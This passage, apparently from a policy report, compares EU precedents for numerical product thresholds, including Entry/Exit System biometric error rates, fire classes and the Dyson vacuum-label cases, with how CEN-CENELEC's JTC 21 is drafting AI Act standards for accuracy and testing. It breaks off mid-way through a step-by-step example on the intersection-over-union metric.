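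According to the European Commission's page on these specifications, manufacturers must follow them or show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. This is a stricter duty than a harmonised standard creates. The specifications became applicable on 25 July 2024, and by 19 August the Commission had drafted changes to them in *Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024).

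### Biometric checks at the border

The closest precedent for AI comes from border law. The EU's Entry/Exit System uses fingerprints and a facial image to register travellers from outside the EU on short stays. The regulation that created it, Regulation (EU) 2017/2226, left the required accuracy to the European Commission, which set it in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019). A committee of member states and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, each gave an opinion.

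| Task | Fixed error rate | Limit on the other error |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 0.05% false matches | Below 0.5% missed matches |
| Verification by face | 0.05% false matches | Below 1% missed matches |
| Identification by fingerprint | 0.1% false positives | Below 1.5% missed matches |
| Identification by fingerprint and face | 0.1% false positives | Below 1% missed matches |

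Verification compares a traveller with one stored record, and identification searches the whole database. Because reducing missed matches tends to increase false ones, the Commission fixed the false match rate and capped the missed match rate, so a supplier cannot meet the cap by accepting every face. The same approach would work for melanoma software, with a fixed rate of false alarms and a maximum share of missed cancers.

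eu-LISA, the agency that runs the system, has to measure its accuracy in operation at least once a month, using data from each member state. To count false positives, the system searches the database for a traveller's biometrics with that person's own record left out, so any match must be wrong. It then searches with the record included and counts how often it fails to find it. Both procedures are automatic and need no human judgement. Counts of false matches and missed matches in verification are slightly less certain because, as the decision acknowledges in a note, an undetected impostor might be among the supposedly genuine travellers.

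The Commission's reason for choosing 1%, rather than 0.5% or 2%, is harder to find because the recitals do not explain the figures. They state only that the decision creates no new standards and is consistent with those of the International Civil Aviation Organization. An eu-LISA report describes a trial of technical options that the Commission initiated before the system existed, but the decision does not mention the trial.

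The ceilings apply to travellers as a whole, so a system can meet them while performing poorly for a small group, as in the melanoma example. If face verification failed for 10% of a group that makes up 5% of travellers, and for 0.5% of everyone else, the overall failure rate would still be under the 1% ceiling. A monthly test could show such a difference if it recorded the relevant groups, but that would require collecting more sensitive data.

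### Fire classes of building products

Legislators can also put the number in the law itself, as the EU did when it capped the tar yield of cigarettes and left the measuring method to ISO standards. For construction products, Regulation (EU) No 305/2011 fixes no values but lets the Commission set classes of performance and "threshold levels", which are minimum or maximum values. Standards bodies must use any classes the Commission has set, and may set their own classes or thresholds only under a Commission mandate. Regulation (EU) 2024/3110, which is replacing the 2011 law in stages, keeps these powers with the Commission.

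In fire safety, the test method, the class limits and the class a building needs are set in three different places. In one of the main tests for wall and ceiling materials, a gas burner heats a corner lined with the product while instruments record how fast the fire grows. The procedure is in a European standard, EN 13823. The class limits are in a Commission act, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/364, and for fire growth they are 120 watts per second for class B, 250 for class C and 750 for class D. National building rules determine which class a hospital stairwell needs.

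This arrangement answers much of the objection by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues that a uniform threshold cannot work for uses that vary so widely. Europe can agree on how to measure and what each class means, and still require different classes in a stairwell and a garden shed. Similarly, a standard could define several accuracy classes for melanoma software, and health authorities could require a higher class for software that replaces a dermatologist than for software that supports one.

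Under this system, a national authority has less freedom to respond to gaps in a European standard. Germany used to require additional national approval for pipe seals, mineral wool insulation and gates that already carried the CE marking, because it considered the standards incomplete. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled, under the predecessor of the 2011 regulation, that Germany had broken EU law and should have used the procedures for challenging the standards themselves.

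### Acceptable risk in medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices follow EN ISO 14971, a risk management standard under which they identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risk and check what remains. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. Manufacturers write their own criteria and then apply them, much as providers do under Article 9 of the AI Act.

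The dispute was about how far that freedom went. The EU's medical device directives required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The 2007 international standard mentioned a weaker approach, reducing risks to as low as is "reasonably practicable", which allows a company to consider cost. It also let manufacturers ignore risks they considered negligible. A company could therefore follow the standard and still fail to meet the law's requirements, which a harmonised standard should prevent.

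CEN and CENELEC dealt with the conflict in 2012 by publishing a new European edition, EN ISO 14971:2012. It left the main text, including the requirements, unchanged and added annexes comparing the standard with the directives. The annexes listed seven points on which the standard differed from the law, including the manufacturer's discretion over which risks are acceptable. The Commission cited this edition, which appears next to the 2007 ISO number in the same 2020 list as the glucose standard.

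Under the main text, manufacturers could consider cost, but according to an annex, the law did not allow this. Many complained that they could not reduce every risk "as far as possible", because they could always add another safety feature. Notified bodies published a joint interpretation in 2014 to make the annexes workable. In the medical device regulations of 2017, legislators then clarified that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. Manufacturers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk within that legal limit.

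The AI Act could produce the same kind of dispute. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which also makes no reference to cost. If the AI standard on risk management lets providers stop reducing risks before that point, its Annex Z, which maps the standard's clauses to the law, will have to show the difference, or the Commission will have to refuse or restrict the citation.

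### The vacuum cleaner test

Unlike the parties in these cases, those involved in the EU's energy label for vacuum cleaners could not agree on what a good measurement looked like. From September 2014, mains-powered cleaners had to carry a label grading their energy efficiency from A to G. The grade depended on how much electricity a cleaner used and how well it picked up dust. Testers measured both with an empty dust container.

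Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected to testing with an empty bag. Ćapeta (2023), an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, explains why in her opinion in *Dyson and Others v Commission*. As the bag of a conventional cleaner fills, dust clogs its pores, which reduces airflow and suction. A bagless cleaner does not lose suction as it fills. An empty-bag test therefore measures a bagged cleaner at its best, and Dyson believed its competitors were getting better grades than they deserved. Those competitors could not mention the problem on the label, because the Court ruled in 2018 that nobody may add information about the test conditions.

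CENELEC's standard, EN 60312-1:2013, did include a test with dust, in section 5.9. The Commission left that section out when it cited the standard in August 2014, so only the empty-container test counted for the label. Both the number and the method therefore depended on the Commission, although CENELEC had written the method. The Commission can restrict citations for other products too, as it did with the radio equipment standards EN 18031.

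The Commission's reason was repeatability. The General Court of the European Union's *Dyson v European Commission* (2021) describes the difficulty. In section 5.9, the tester feeds dust into the cleaner until one of three things happens:

- the cleaner's own indicator signals that the container is full;
- the pressure inside has dropped by 40%;
- the tester has fed in 100 grams of dust per litre of usable volume.

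Two cleaners could therefore reach the "dust-loaded" state at quite different levels of filling. According to a note in the standard, the method was not meant to represent any specific level. The method could show how much one cleaner's performance fell as it filled up, but the court did not consider it suitable for comparing different models, which is what an energy label is for. In a separate regulation, the Commission accepted the same test for checking how long a cleaner's motor lasts. The court saw no contradiction, because a durability test only has to establish whether a motor survives a set number of hours. Evidence that a test works therefore means little unless somebody states the purpose it works for.

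The Commission had tried to obtain a better method. In 2004 it asked CENELEC for tests that reflected real use as far as possible, favoured no type of cleaner and gave accurate and reproducible results. The tests also had to prevent manufacturers from programming a cleaner to recognise a test cycle and react to it. A 2008 grant agreement paid for round robin tests, in which several laboratories repeat the same test on the same sample. The committee's experts had warned that they would hesitate to put any draft to a vote without round robin tests. In October 2013 a working group of the IEC, the international standards body for electrical engineering, was still discussing the dust-loaded method. According to its minutes, the members had already discussed the matter "ad nauseum" and would leave the section unchanged.

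Dyson lost its first case in 2015. BBC News' *Dyson loses EU energy labels claim* reported that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, accepted that dust reduces performance but held that the Commission could not use dust-loaded tests because they were not reliable, accurate and reproducible. In 2017 the Court of Justice overturned most of that judgment. The energy labelling directive required information about consumption "during use", and the judges called this an essential element of the law, which the Commission had no power to change. The test therefore had to match real conditions as closely as possible, with the container filled to some level, while still being scientifically valid and giving accurate information.

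The case went back to the General Court of the European Union, which had to apply this formula. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the court treated realism and scientific validity as separate conditions and required a test to meet both. Testing with an empty container failed the realism condition, so the court annulled the entire label regulation without examining whether any dust-loaded test was scientifically valid. It added that if no test could meet both conditions, the Commission could propose a change to the directive. Ćapeta later said more bluntly that the Commission could choose between different tests with dust or have no test at all.

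So repeatability could not compensate for a lack of realism. Parliament and the Council had given realism priority by writing "during use" into the directive, fifteen times by Ćapeta's count, and the court applied that choice rather than making a scientific judgment of its own. Without such a phrase in the law, an unrealistic test would be much harder to challenge. The AI Act requires tests and thresholds appropriate to a system's intended purpose, which also favours realistic tests but leaves more room for argument.

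Dyson then claimed €176.1 million in damages and lost. In its 2021 judgment, the General Court found that the Commission had had legitimate doubts about the dust-loaded test and that its mistake was excusable. The court also held that one can presume a method in a harmonised standard is scientifically and technically valid, but that the Commission does not have to use the method if it considers that it fails the legal criteria. Ćapeta disagreed with part of this reasoning because Dyson had challenged the choice of the empty test, not the rejection of section 5.9. The Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the judgment, according to its press release, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners* (2024).

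Later technical evidence gives some support to both sides. A CENELEC report of February 2019 found that as testers used more dust, results became harder to reproduce and electricity consumption tended to fall. In an efficiency grade, the lower consumption partly offsets the loss of cleaning performance. By November 2023, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) for draft new rules, round robin tests had given acceptable results for a new set of methods, including testing with a partly filled container. The drafters had defined "partly filled" as 100 grams per litre, one of the three stopping points in section 5.9.

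Under the new method, EUnited Cleaning, an association of manufacturers of commercial cleaners, found that dust in the container lowered the average pick-up from carpets by only 1.4 percentage points. Moving the cleaner over the carpet three times instead of five, a change nobody had challenged in court, lowered it by 5.6%. An average can hide large differences between bagged and bagless models, though, and Dyson's complaint was about those differences. The draft also lowered the minimum carpet pick-up from 75% to 70% to allow for the new test conditions. Anyone who changes a test method also has to reconsider the threshold, because otherwise a product may fail without having become any worse.

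Vacuum cleaners still had no energy label in April 2026, more than seven years after the judgment, according to the European Commission's product page. ECOS, which represents environmental interests in standardisation, had called scrapping the whole regulation a bad idea, though it agreed that the case raised a real question about how well label tests reflect everyday use. An imperfect label might have served consumers better than none, but the court could not keep it because the whole label depended on the test it had found unlawful.

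### How far the comparison with AI goes

These precedents closely match some AI systems. Melanoma software and face verification perform a narrow task, and a tester can establish the right answer from a biopsy or an identity document. Little in principle prevents a committee or the Commission from setting a number for them, as the Commission did for the border system. But the AI standards lack time. Their first deadline gave CEN and CENELEC less than two years, while CENELEC and its partners took from 2004 to 2023 to arrive at an acceptable test with a partly filled dust container.

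The comparison is weaker for systems whose task is open-ended. A glucose meter measures one quantity, and comparing its reading with the laboratory value shows how far off it is. An assistant for recruiters might summarise applications, rank candidates and answer questions about them, and a test can cover only a sample of what its users will ask. A committee would first have to agree on what counts as ordinary use of such an assistant. Even vacuum cleaners were hard to compare because there were three definitions of a filled dust container.

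Often there is also no known right answer to test an AI system against. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan, so it can count the bad loans it granted but not the good ones it refused. The HIV specifications can require a test to detect every positive specimen because other tests can confirm which specimens are positive. Creditworthiness has no equivalent check, and better drafting of the standard can't supply one.

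AI systems also change more easily than the older products. A manufacturer of HIV screening tests generally has to check each new batch on at least 100 negative specimens before release, and each batch is supposed to be the same as the last. A software provider may deliberately change its product every month, and its users and their data change too, so a result from before the sale can quickly go out of date. The border system's monthly measurements address this well, but they depend on a central operator that can create test cases with known answers. A hospital or an employer using a bought-in system usually has no such operator and no known answers to test against.

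The greatest difference is in the kind of harm. Doctors can estimate what a wrong glucose reading does to a patient, and engineers can measure how much faster a fire spreads. No comparable scale exists for unfair treatment because of ethnicity, and people disagree about whether a low average error rate can excuse it. This is why the Entry/Exit System doesn't rely on its error ceilings alone. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that the system's regulation also requires transparent and fair decisions and gives travellers the right to seek correction or redress. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system needs similar protection even if the system has passed its accuracy test, because a pass mark set for thousands of applicants is weak evidence of how the system treated any one of them.

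## How a proposed method becomes a European standard

A test method usually gets into a European standard because an expert writes it into a draft, the other experts in the working group accept it, and enough national standards bodies then vote for the draft. The national bodies vote on the whole document, never on the method alone. Suppose a Danish statistician wants the JTC 21 standard on accuracy to account for uncertainty by requiring the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to reach the provider's threshold, both overall and in every relevant group. At a threshold of 90%, the melanoma software that found 92 of 100 cancers would fail, so some providers would probably oppose the rule.

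The procedural rules in CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), last revised in January 2026, determine who can help or stop her at each stage.

### The request and its deadlines

When the Commission requests standards, the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, on which each national member has one delegate, decide by weighted vote whether to accept. The statistician can influence the decision at this stage only by persuading her national standards body.

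The Commission adopted its first standardisation request on AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act appeared in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, with a deadline of April 2025, and so began work on the standards before the Act's wording was final. The Commission announced in its 2024 work programme for standardisation that it would seek a revision of the request, and replaced it on 23 June 2025.

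The new request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. No draft could have met it by the normal route, because the public enquiry alone takes twelve weeks and none of the main drafts had reached that stage. That September, the JTC 21 secretariat told member states' officials that the new deadline was August 2026, when the high-risk rules were then due to apply. Its slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give that date and also project the first standards for the second half of 2026, which was correct for one of them.

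The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would probably have to extend it or issue another to cover anything CEN and CENELEC finish after that date.

In November 2025, Commission representatives told JTC 21 that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. A related problem, according to the secretariat's slides, was that the committee had attracted many experts who had never drafted a standard.

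### Proposing new work

Each standard starts as a proposal for a "new work item". The proposal can come from a national standards body, a technical committee, the Commission, an international organisation or a European trade, professional or scientific association. An individual cannot submit one, so the statistician would have to go through Danish Standards, the national body in her country. The members then vote on the proposal, and at least five of them must commit to taking part. If she wants to add only a single clause, she would do better to join the group already drafting the accuracy standard.

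Some texts come from ISO and IEC instead. Before a European committee drafts anything, it must check whether an acceptable international standard exists or whether the international bodies could develop one. Agreements between the European and international organisations allow both sides to vote on the same text in parallel. The standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is being developed this way, with ISO and IEC in the lead. The European members may adopt such a text unchanged, as CEN did with the standard for glucose meters, or agree on "common modifications" for Europe. The statistician would find it harder to get her clause into an international text, because she would also have to convince experts from countries where the AI Act does not apply.

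Starting a project triggers a "standstill", during which national bodies may not, with few exceptions, publish a new national standard on the same subject without the Technical Board's permission. If the statistician loses the argument in JTC 21, Danish Standards generally cannot issue a stricter Danish test without that permission.

### Drafting and comments

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. National standards bodies appoint most of the experts, and organisations with observer status, such as trade union and consumer bodies, can appoint others. The experts serve in a personal capacity, but under the rules they should know their national body's position, because that body will vote on the result. Staff from the Commission's AI Office attend the working groups and comment on whether the drafts satisfy the request, but they cannot vote.

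The statistician has more influence at this stage than at any other. She can write the clause herself and submit it as a contribution or as a comment on somebody else's draft. The project editor then proposes a response to each comment, and experts who disagree can file a "reconsideration request" for the group to discuss. According to the December 2025 issue of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, the group on risk management had to work through more than 400 of these requests. With so many comments, the editor probably has more influence than any other individual, since a response that nobody contests can go into the draft without much discussion.

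Experts from companies might object that the clause is too strict for products with little test data. The group could then delete the clause, or it could change "shall" to "should", which in a standard turns a requirement into a recommendation. It could also let providers use a different interval if they document their reasons. Either of the last two changes would keep the statistician's method in the document but let a provider comply without using it.

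When the working group finishes, the draft goes to the full JTC 21, whose members are countries rather than experts. Each country sends one joint delegation for CEN and CENELEC, normally of at most three people, which is supposed to present a national view that takes all affected interests into account. The chair and the secretary must set aside their own countries' positions and have no vote.

### What consensus means

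The chair decides whether a draft is ready for the national bodies' vote "on the basis of the consensus principle". CEN and CENELEC take their definition of consensus from the standard EN 45020, which describes it as general agreement in which no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments. The chair must first try for unanimity, but consensus does not require it.

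A majority is easier to establish than a consensus because it only requires counting. If 20 countries support the Wilson clause and five oppose it, there is a clear majority. But if the five keep objecting and most of Europe's medical software firms support them, the chair should not find a consensus. Consensus is also possible without majority support, for example if six countries want the clause and the others don't mind it.

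The definition gives no figures for "important" or "substantial", so much depends on the chair's judgement. If the committee cannot reach consensus, or the chair is in doubt, it can decide by a majority of its members and record the sustained opposition. The rule on recording opposition mentions national members and participating partner organisations, but not individual experts. An expert can object during discussion, but the objection carries formal weight only if one of these bodies adopts it.

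Scientific agreement is different from committee approval. Statisticians can calculate how often a 95% Wilson interval contains the true rate, and the answer does not depend on who attends the meeting. A committee can approve a poor method because the people who know its faults are not there, or reject a good one because an industry will not accept its cost. The voting rules do not require anyone to try out a method before the vote. The working group that left the dust-loaded vacuum cleaner test unchanged was tired of discussing it and had not shown that the test was sound.

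### The enquiry

CEN or CENELEC then sends the draft to the national bodies for a twelve-week enquiry. A national body can ask for four more weeks, but only before the enquiry begins. In November 2025, Commission representatives said that before the enquiry they would assess every AI draft the Commission had requested, so the text may already have changed to satisfy the Commission when the national bodies receive it.

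Anyone in a member country may comment on the draft through the national standards body, even if they don't belong to that body. The national bodies send in their comments and vote for or against the draft. A provider that failed to stop the Wilson clause in the working group can try again at this stage, as can a patients' organisation that wants a stricter clause. National deadlines can be earlier than the European one, because each body needs time to settle its position.

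JTC 21 has to decide what to do about each comment, though it can ask a working group to prepare the answers. What happens next depends on the vote and on those decisions:

- If the vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes, it may publish the standard without another vote.
- In other cases it normally prepares a final text for a formal vote, even if the draft failed the vote at the enquiry.
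- It may also hold a second enquiry, but never a third.

If the second enquiry shows that consensus is not possible, the committee should abandon the project or consider publishing the text as another kind of document, such as a technical specification. Technical specifications exist partly for subjects on which a full standard lacks support or the technology is still developing. They can suit an unsettled test method because CEN and CENELEC may publish two competing specifications with different methods. Companies could then use the statistician's method and gain experience with it, but it would give them no presumption of conformity, because a technical specification is not a European standard.

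### The formal vote and the weight of each country

In the formal vote, the national bodies have eight weeks to accept or reject the final text as a whole. They cannot attach conditions, and they must give reasons for voting against. After approval, the committee may correct obvious editorial mistakes, and in exceptional cases the Technical Board can allow a limited technical change to prevent a deficient standard. All other comments are held until the next review. Voting on the whole text favours whatever is already in the draft, because a national body that objects only to the Wilson clause has to decide whether the clause is bad enough to reject the entire accuracy standard.

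JTC 21 is a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, but one of the two leads on each standard and applies its own voting thresholds. A proposal must meet two conditions, and abstentions do not count in either.

| | CEN | CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| National members in favour | At least 55% of those voting | More than half of those voting |
| Weighted result | Countries in favour have at least 65% of the voting countries' population | At least 71% of weighted votes in favour |
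| Weight of Germany | 83.5 million people | 29 votes |
| Weight of the Netherlands | 18.0 million people | 13 votes |
| Weight of Denmark | 6.0 million people | 7 votes |
| Weight of Malta | 0.6 million people | 3 votes |

Germany's vote has about 145 times the weight of Malta's in CEN, but less than ten times in CENELEC. JTC 21 can transfer a project between the two organisations by simple majority if it thinks the content justifies this, and the transfer also changes which voting weights apply.

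The 29 members from the European Economic Area (EEA) decide the vote on requested standards. In CEN and CENELEC, these are the EU countries, Norway and Iceland. Under CEN's rules, if all 29 vote, at least 16 must be in favour, and they must also represent a large enough share of the population. Germany and France together have 33.3% of the population, slightly too little to block a standard that everyone else supports. Adding Denmark brings them only to 34.6%, but adding the Netherlands instead brings them to 37.3%, enough to block it. So even if the statistician wins over Danish Standards, she still needs allies who can persuade the standards bodies in larger countries.

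### What changed in 2022

CEN and CENELEC also have five members outside the EEA: the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. These five account for 27% of the population in CEN's table of voting weights. Under Regulation (EU) 2022/2480, only the national bodies of the EU and the EEA can make the main decisions on requested standards, including whether to accept a request, start the necessary projects, and adopt, revise or withdraw the standards.

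CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* puts this into practice by requiring two counts of the votes on requested work, one for all members and one for the EEA members alone. A standard passes if the EEA members approve it, whatever the result among all members. If the EEA members reject it but the full membership approves it, the Technical Board discusses the matter, and if the board cannot agree, the EEA members decide by weighted vote.

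The older rule, which still applies to ordinary European standards, counts the EEA votes separately only when a proposal has failed among all members. EEA members can therefore get a failed proposal adopted, but they cannot block one that has passed. Suppose EEA countries with 60% of the area's population vote for a standard, as do the five members outside the EEA. Together they represent 71% of the total population, which meets CEN's population condition. Under the new rule the same proposal would fail, because the EEA members' vote is decisive and 60% is not enough.

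The non-EEA members keep some influence because their experts still draft standards and their national bodies still comment and vote. The reform also does not change companies' position within each national body. A large American company with a French subsidiary, for example, may be able to contribute through AFNOR.

After a successful vote, the Technical Board notes the approval unless somebody has appealed. All members normally have six months to publish the text as a national standard, without changing its technical content, and must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. If the standard passed only on the EEA count, these duties bind only the EEA members and the other members that voted for it. The committee then reviews the standard at least every five years, so someone who thinks a test method in it is wrong may have to wait years for a review.

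### The shortcuts of October 2025

The AI standards were so late that on 30 September 2025 the Technical Boards postponed all new AI projects not directly linked to the request until the requested standards had been through the enquiry. JTC 21 had a long list of other work. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, later counted 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in development.

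A second package followed at a meeting on 14–16 October. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes three measures, intended to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments".
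- If a draft got a positive vote at the enquiry, it could go straight to publication without a formal vote.
- In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after publication.

Leaders of several of the standards projects protested in a letter that handing drafts to a group of handpicked experts breaks the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) adds that drafters expected the faster process to do serious harm. According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the areas where test methods matter most.

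CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted the Annex III organisations, which represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They said they had to balance inclusiveness and consensus against the urgent need for standards. The working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone.

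The organisations have the better legal argument on the formal vote. Their rules let a committee skip the vote after a positive enquiry if it has accepted no technical changes. But the rules also require the committee to decide on each comment, and some comments may show that a change is necessary. A committee that puts off every comment until the next version meets the no-changes condition too easily. If a commenter pointed out that a test method failed for small groups of patients, JTC 21 could publish the method anyway, and once the Commission cited the standard, providers could rely on it until a corrected version was ready.

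The objection to the drafting group is stronger. The rules assign drafting to working groups, and national bodies and observer organisations choose the experts in those groups. A committee may set up informal groups for preparatory tasks, but finishing a delayed standard goes well beyond preparation. CEN and CENELEC pointed to the enquiry as the safeguard for everyone outside the small group, but it would have been a weak one because their own package allowed JTC 21 to postpone dealing with the enquiry comments.

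The working groups seem to have kept more control than the announcement suggested. The November issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the JTC 21 chair took the experts' concerns into account in preparing a plan to carry out the measures. In January 2026 experts reviewed the drafts on bias and datasets at a three-day workshop in Delft, and on two days that month they discussed reconsideration requests about accuracy and robustness.

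### How EN 18286 got through

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry. Among many other things, it requires providers to have procedures for testing their AI systems, but it deals more with how a company is organised than with how a product performs. One might therefore have expected it to be less controversial than a standard on bias.

The members approved the project in October 2024, according to adamleonsmith's blog post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The working group unanimously agreed on the draft on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the Technical Boards adopted their shortcuts. The enquiry opened on 30 October, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and closed twelve weeks later, on 22 January 2026.

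ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed both of CEN's approval thresholds, one for the share of national bodies in favour and one for the share of the population those bodies represent. The national bodies also submitted 1,288 comments. The experts had agreed on the text unanimously, but fewer than 55% of the voting bodies accepted it. This can happen because the experts speak only for themselves.

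The October package may have contributed to this result. A national body that broadly liked the draft but wanted changes would normally risk little by voting yes and attaching its comments. Under the new measures, a yes vote could have led to publication with those comments unanswered, so voting no was the safer way to get them considered. But ETUC does not give the national bodies' reasons, and some may have thought the draft was poor.

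Without a positive vote, the committee could not use the shortcut. The project editor prepared a response to every comment, and the experts planned to discuss the disputed ones at a meeting in London from 2 to 6 March. DIN (2026) published the German version of the draft on 20 February and accepted public comments until 20 April, long after the European enquiry had closed. A formal vote lasting the full eight weeks would have begun in mid-April, so a comment that reached DIN near the end of its consultation could influence Germany's vote but was unlikely to change the text.

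The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, and this time the standard passed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) dates the approval to June, but Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July. The approval may have become final on the later date. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July. Neither CEN-CENELEC announcement gives the vote count, so readers cannot tell from them which countries changed their votes or how narrow the result was.

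The product page for iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* shows two versions of the scope, one from the enquiry draft and one from a later text. The draft was for organisations that provide AI systems in general. The later text adds that it is primarily intended for those that put high-risk systems on the market or into service. It also drops "improvement" from the aims of the quality management system. This omission may matter to quality managers, because continual improvement is a basic principle of ISO's management standards but can go beyond what a law requires.

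The standard came out about 21 months after the project was approved, more than three years after the first request, and almost a year after the deadline in the second request. If the bias and accuracy drafts also fail their first vote, they will need a similar round of comments and a formal vote.

### The shortcut becomes the rule

CEN and CENELEC described the October measures as temporary, but they are now introducing similar measures for all European standards. Their *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out two rounds of changes. The first, in the last quarter of 2026, cuts the formal vote from eight weeks to four and lets an enquiry begin before the French and German translations are ready.

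From the first quarter of 2027, standards will by default be published straight after a positive enquiry, with a formal vote only if the committee makes technical changes. Unlike the October measures, the new procedure requires the committee to consider all the comments first. This is an improvement, although a committee in a hurry can consider a comment and still leave the text unchanged.

The changes will also apply to existing drafts, possibly including AI standards, that reach the relevant stage after each round takes effect. After a positive enquiry, the committee will have six weeks to tell the CEN-CENELEC Management Centre, which administers the votes, how it wants to proceed. If the committee doesn't reply, the centre will publish the standard. A statistician who finds a mistake in a test method after the enquiry will have to get the committee to act within those six weeks.

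## Which evaluation methods the draft AI standards contain and who has tested them

The drafts that contain tests for AI systems mostly specify how to calculate a score, and none of their public parts gives a pass mark. JTC 21's projects are confidential while experts are drafting, as ETUC notes in its newsletter, so the public usually sees only a title and a short scope until the enquiry. Once it opens, people can get the draft through their national standards body, and some standards shops publish the opening pages.

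The table gives the last recorded step for each document as of early December 2026. The prefix prEN marks a draft European standard.

| Document | What it tests | What the public text contains on pass marks | Last recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Nothing beyond the scope is public | Work item opened 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | No text is public | Work item opened 4 August 2026 |
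| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Metrics, with no passing score | Enquiry opened 19 March 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 23282 | Language systems | Guidance on choosing a method | German enquiry closed 4 November 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | The provider's and deployer's specification defines unwanted bias | German draft edition of November 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | A heading, "Acceptance criteria", without the clause | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 |
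| ISO/IEC 4213 | General performance | Methods of measurement only | Draft registered 29 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness of neural networks | Methods of measurement only | Ballot due to close 27 April 2026 |

### Which part covers accuracy

The prEN 18229 series, called the "AI trustworthiness framework", is supposed to turn Article 15's "appropriate" accuracy into requirements, but sources disagree about which part does so. In February 2026, Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, while Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed logging, transparency and human oversight as Parts 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy and robustness then received their own European work items, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists as Part 4, "Accuracy" (JT021058), and Part 5, "Robustness" (JT021059).

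Accuracy is now in Part 4 and robustness in Part 5, but the old numbering still appears where providers are likely to look. A guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes Part 2 as the accuracy and robustness standard. DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, although its stated scope covers only transparency, so a provider could easily order that draft expecting accuracy requirements and find none.

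In February the working group was about to send its joint text on accuracy and robustness to the Commission, so the August date does not mean that JTC 21 started again from nothing. But DIN lists a draft edition for Part 2 and none for Part 4 or Part 5, so the two documents that matter most for thresholds seem to be the furthest behind.

According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. Because its scope is so broad, it is unlikely to set a numerical threshold and more likely to give a procedure for providers to choose and justify their own.

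### The computer vision draft

The public can read more of prEN 18281 than of most of the other drafts, because iTeh Standards has put the first 13 pages of the enquiry draft online. It covers systems that process images and video and is organised by task, such as detecting objects, tracking them or generating pictures. One clause defines the metrics in 39 entries, some of which cover several metrics. The next clause, which is not public, matches metrics to tasks and gives typical ranges to help testers interpret a result. The draft describes these ranges as "informative", which in a standard means nobody has to meet them.

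Some of its requirements are firm. If one class of cases is much rarer than another, as melanoma is among moles, testers must use balanced accuracy or another established way to correct for the imbalance. If 1% of the moles tested were melanomas, a provider could not rely on the 99% accuracy of a system that flags none of them. The calculation of every metric must also be fully reproducible.

The draft is much weaker on test data. It only recommends that the data represent real operating conditions, and refers readers to prEN 18284, a separate draft on datasets. Its own clause on the size and diversity of test data fills a page at most, since it begins on page 53 and an annex begins on page 54. A provider could follow every formula and still test on easy photographs, unless prEN 18284 prevents it. According to ETUC, prEN 18284 contains metrics for whether a dataset is representative, complete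 and correct. JTC 21 planned to send it to the Commission by mid-June 2026.

The contents list of prEN 18281 also has no Annex Z. As it stood in March, the document could probably support a presumption of conformity only through another standard that referred to it, such as Part 4 on accuracy. The enquiry opened five months late, and iTeh Standards forecasts publication in March 2027.

### One metric, step by step

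Detection accuracy, one of the draft's metrics for object tracking, shows how much a formula can leave open. Suppose software examines photographs of patients' backs and draws a box around each mole it suspects. Dermatologists have already drawn reference boxes around the 100 melanomas in the pictures. (The software and its results are imaginary.)

The tester first has to decide when a box has found a melanoma. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes $A$ and $B$ share divided by the total area they cover:

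$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

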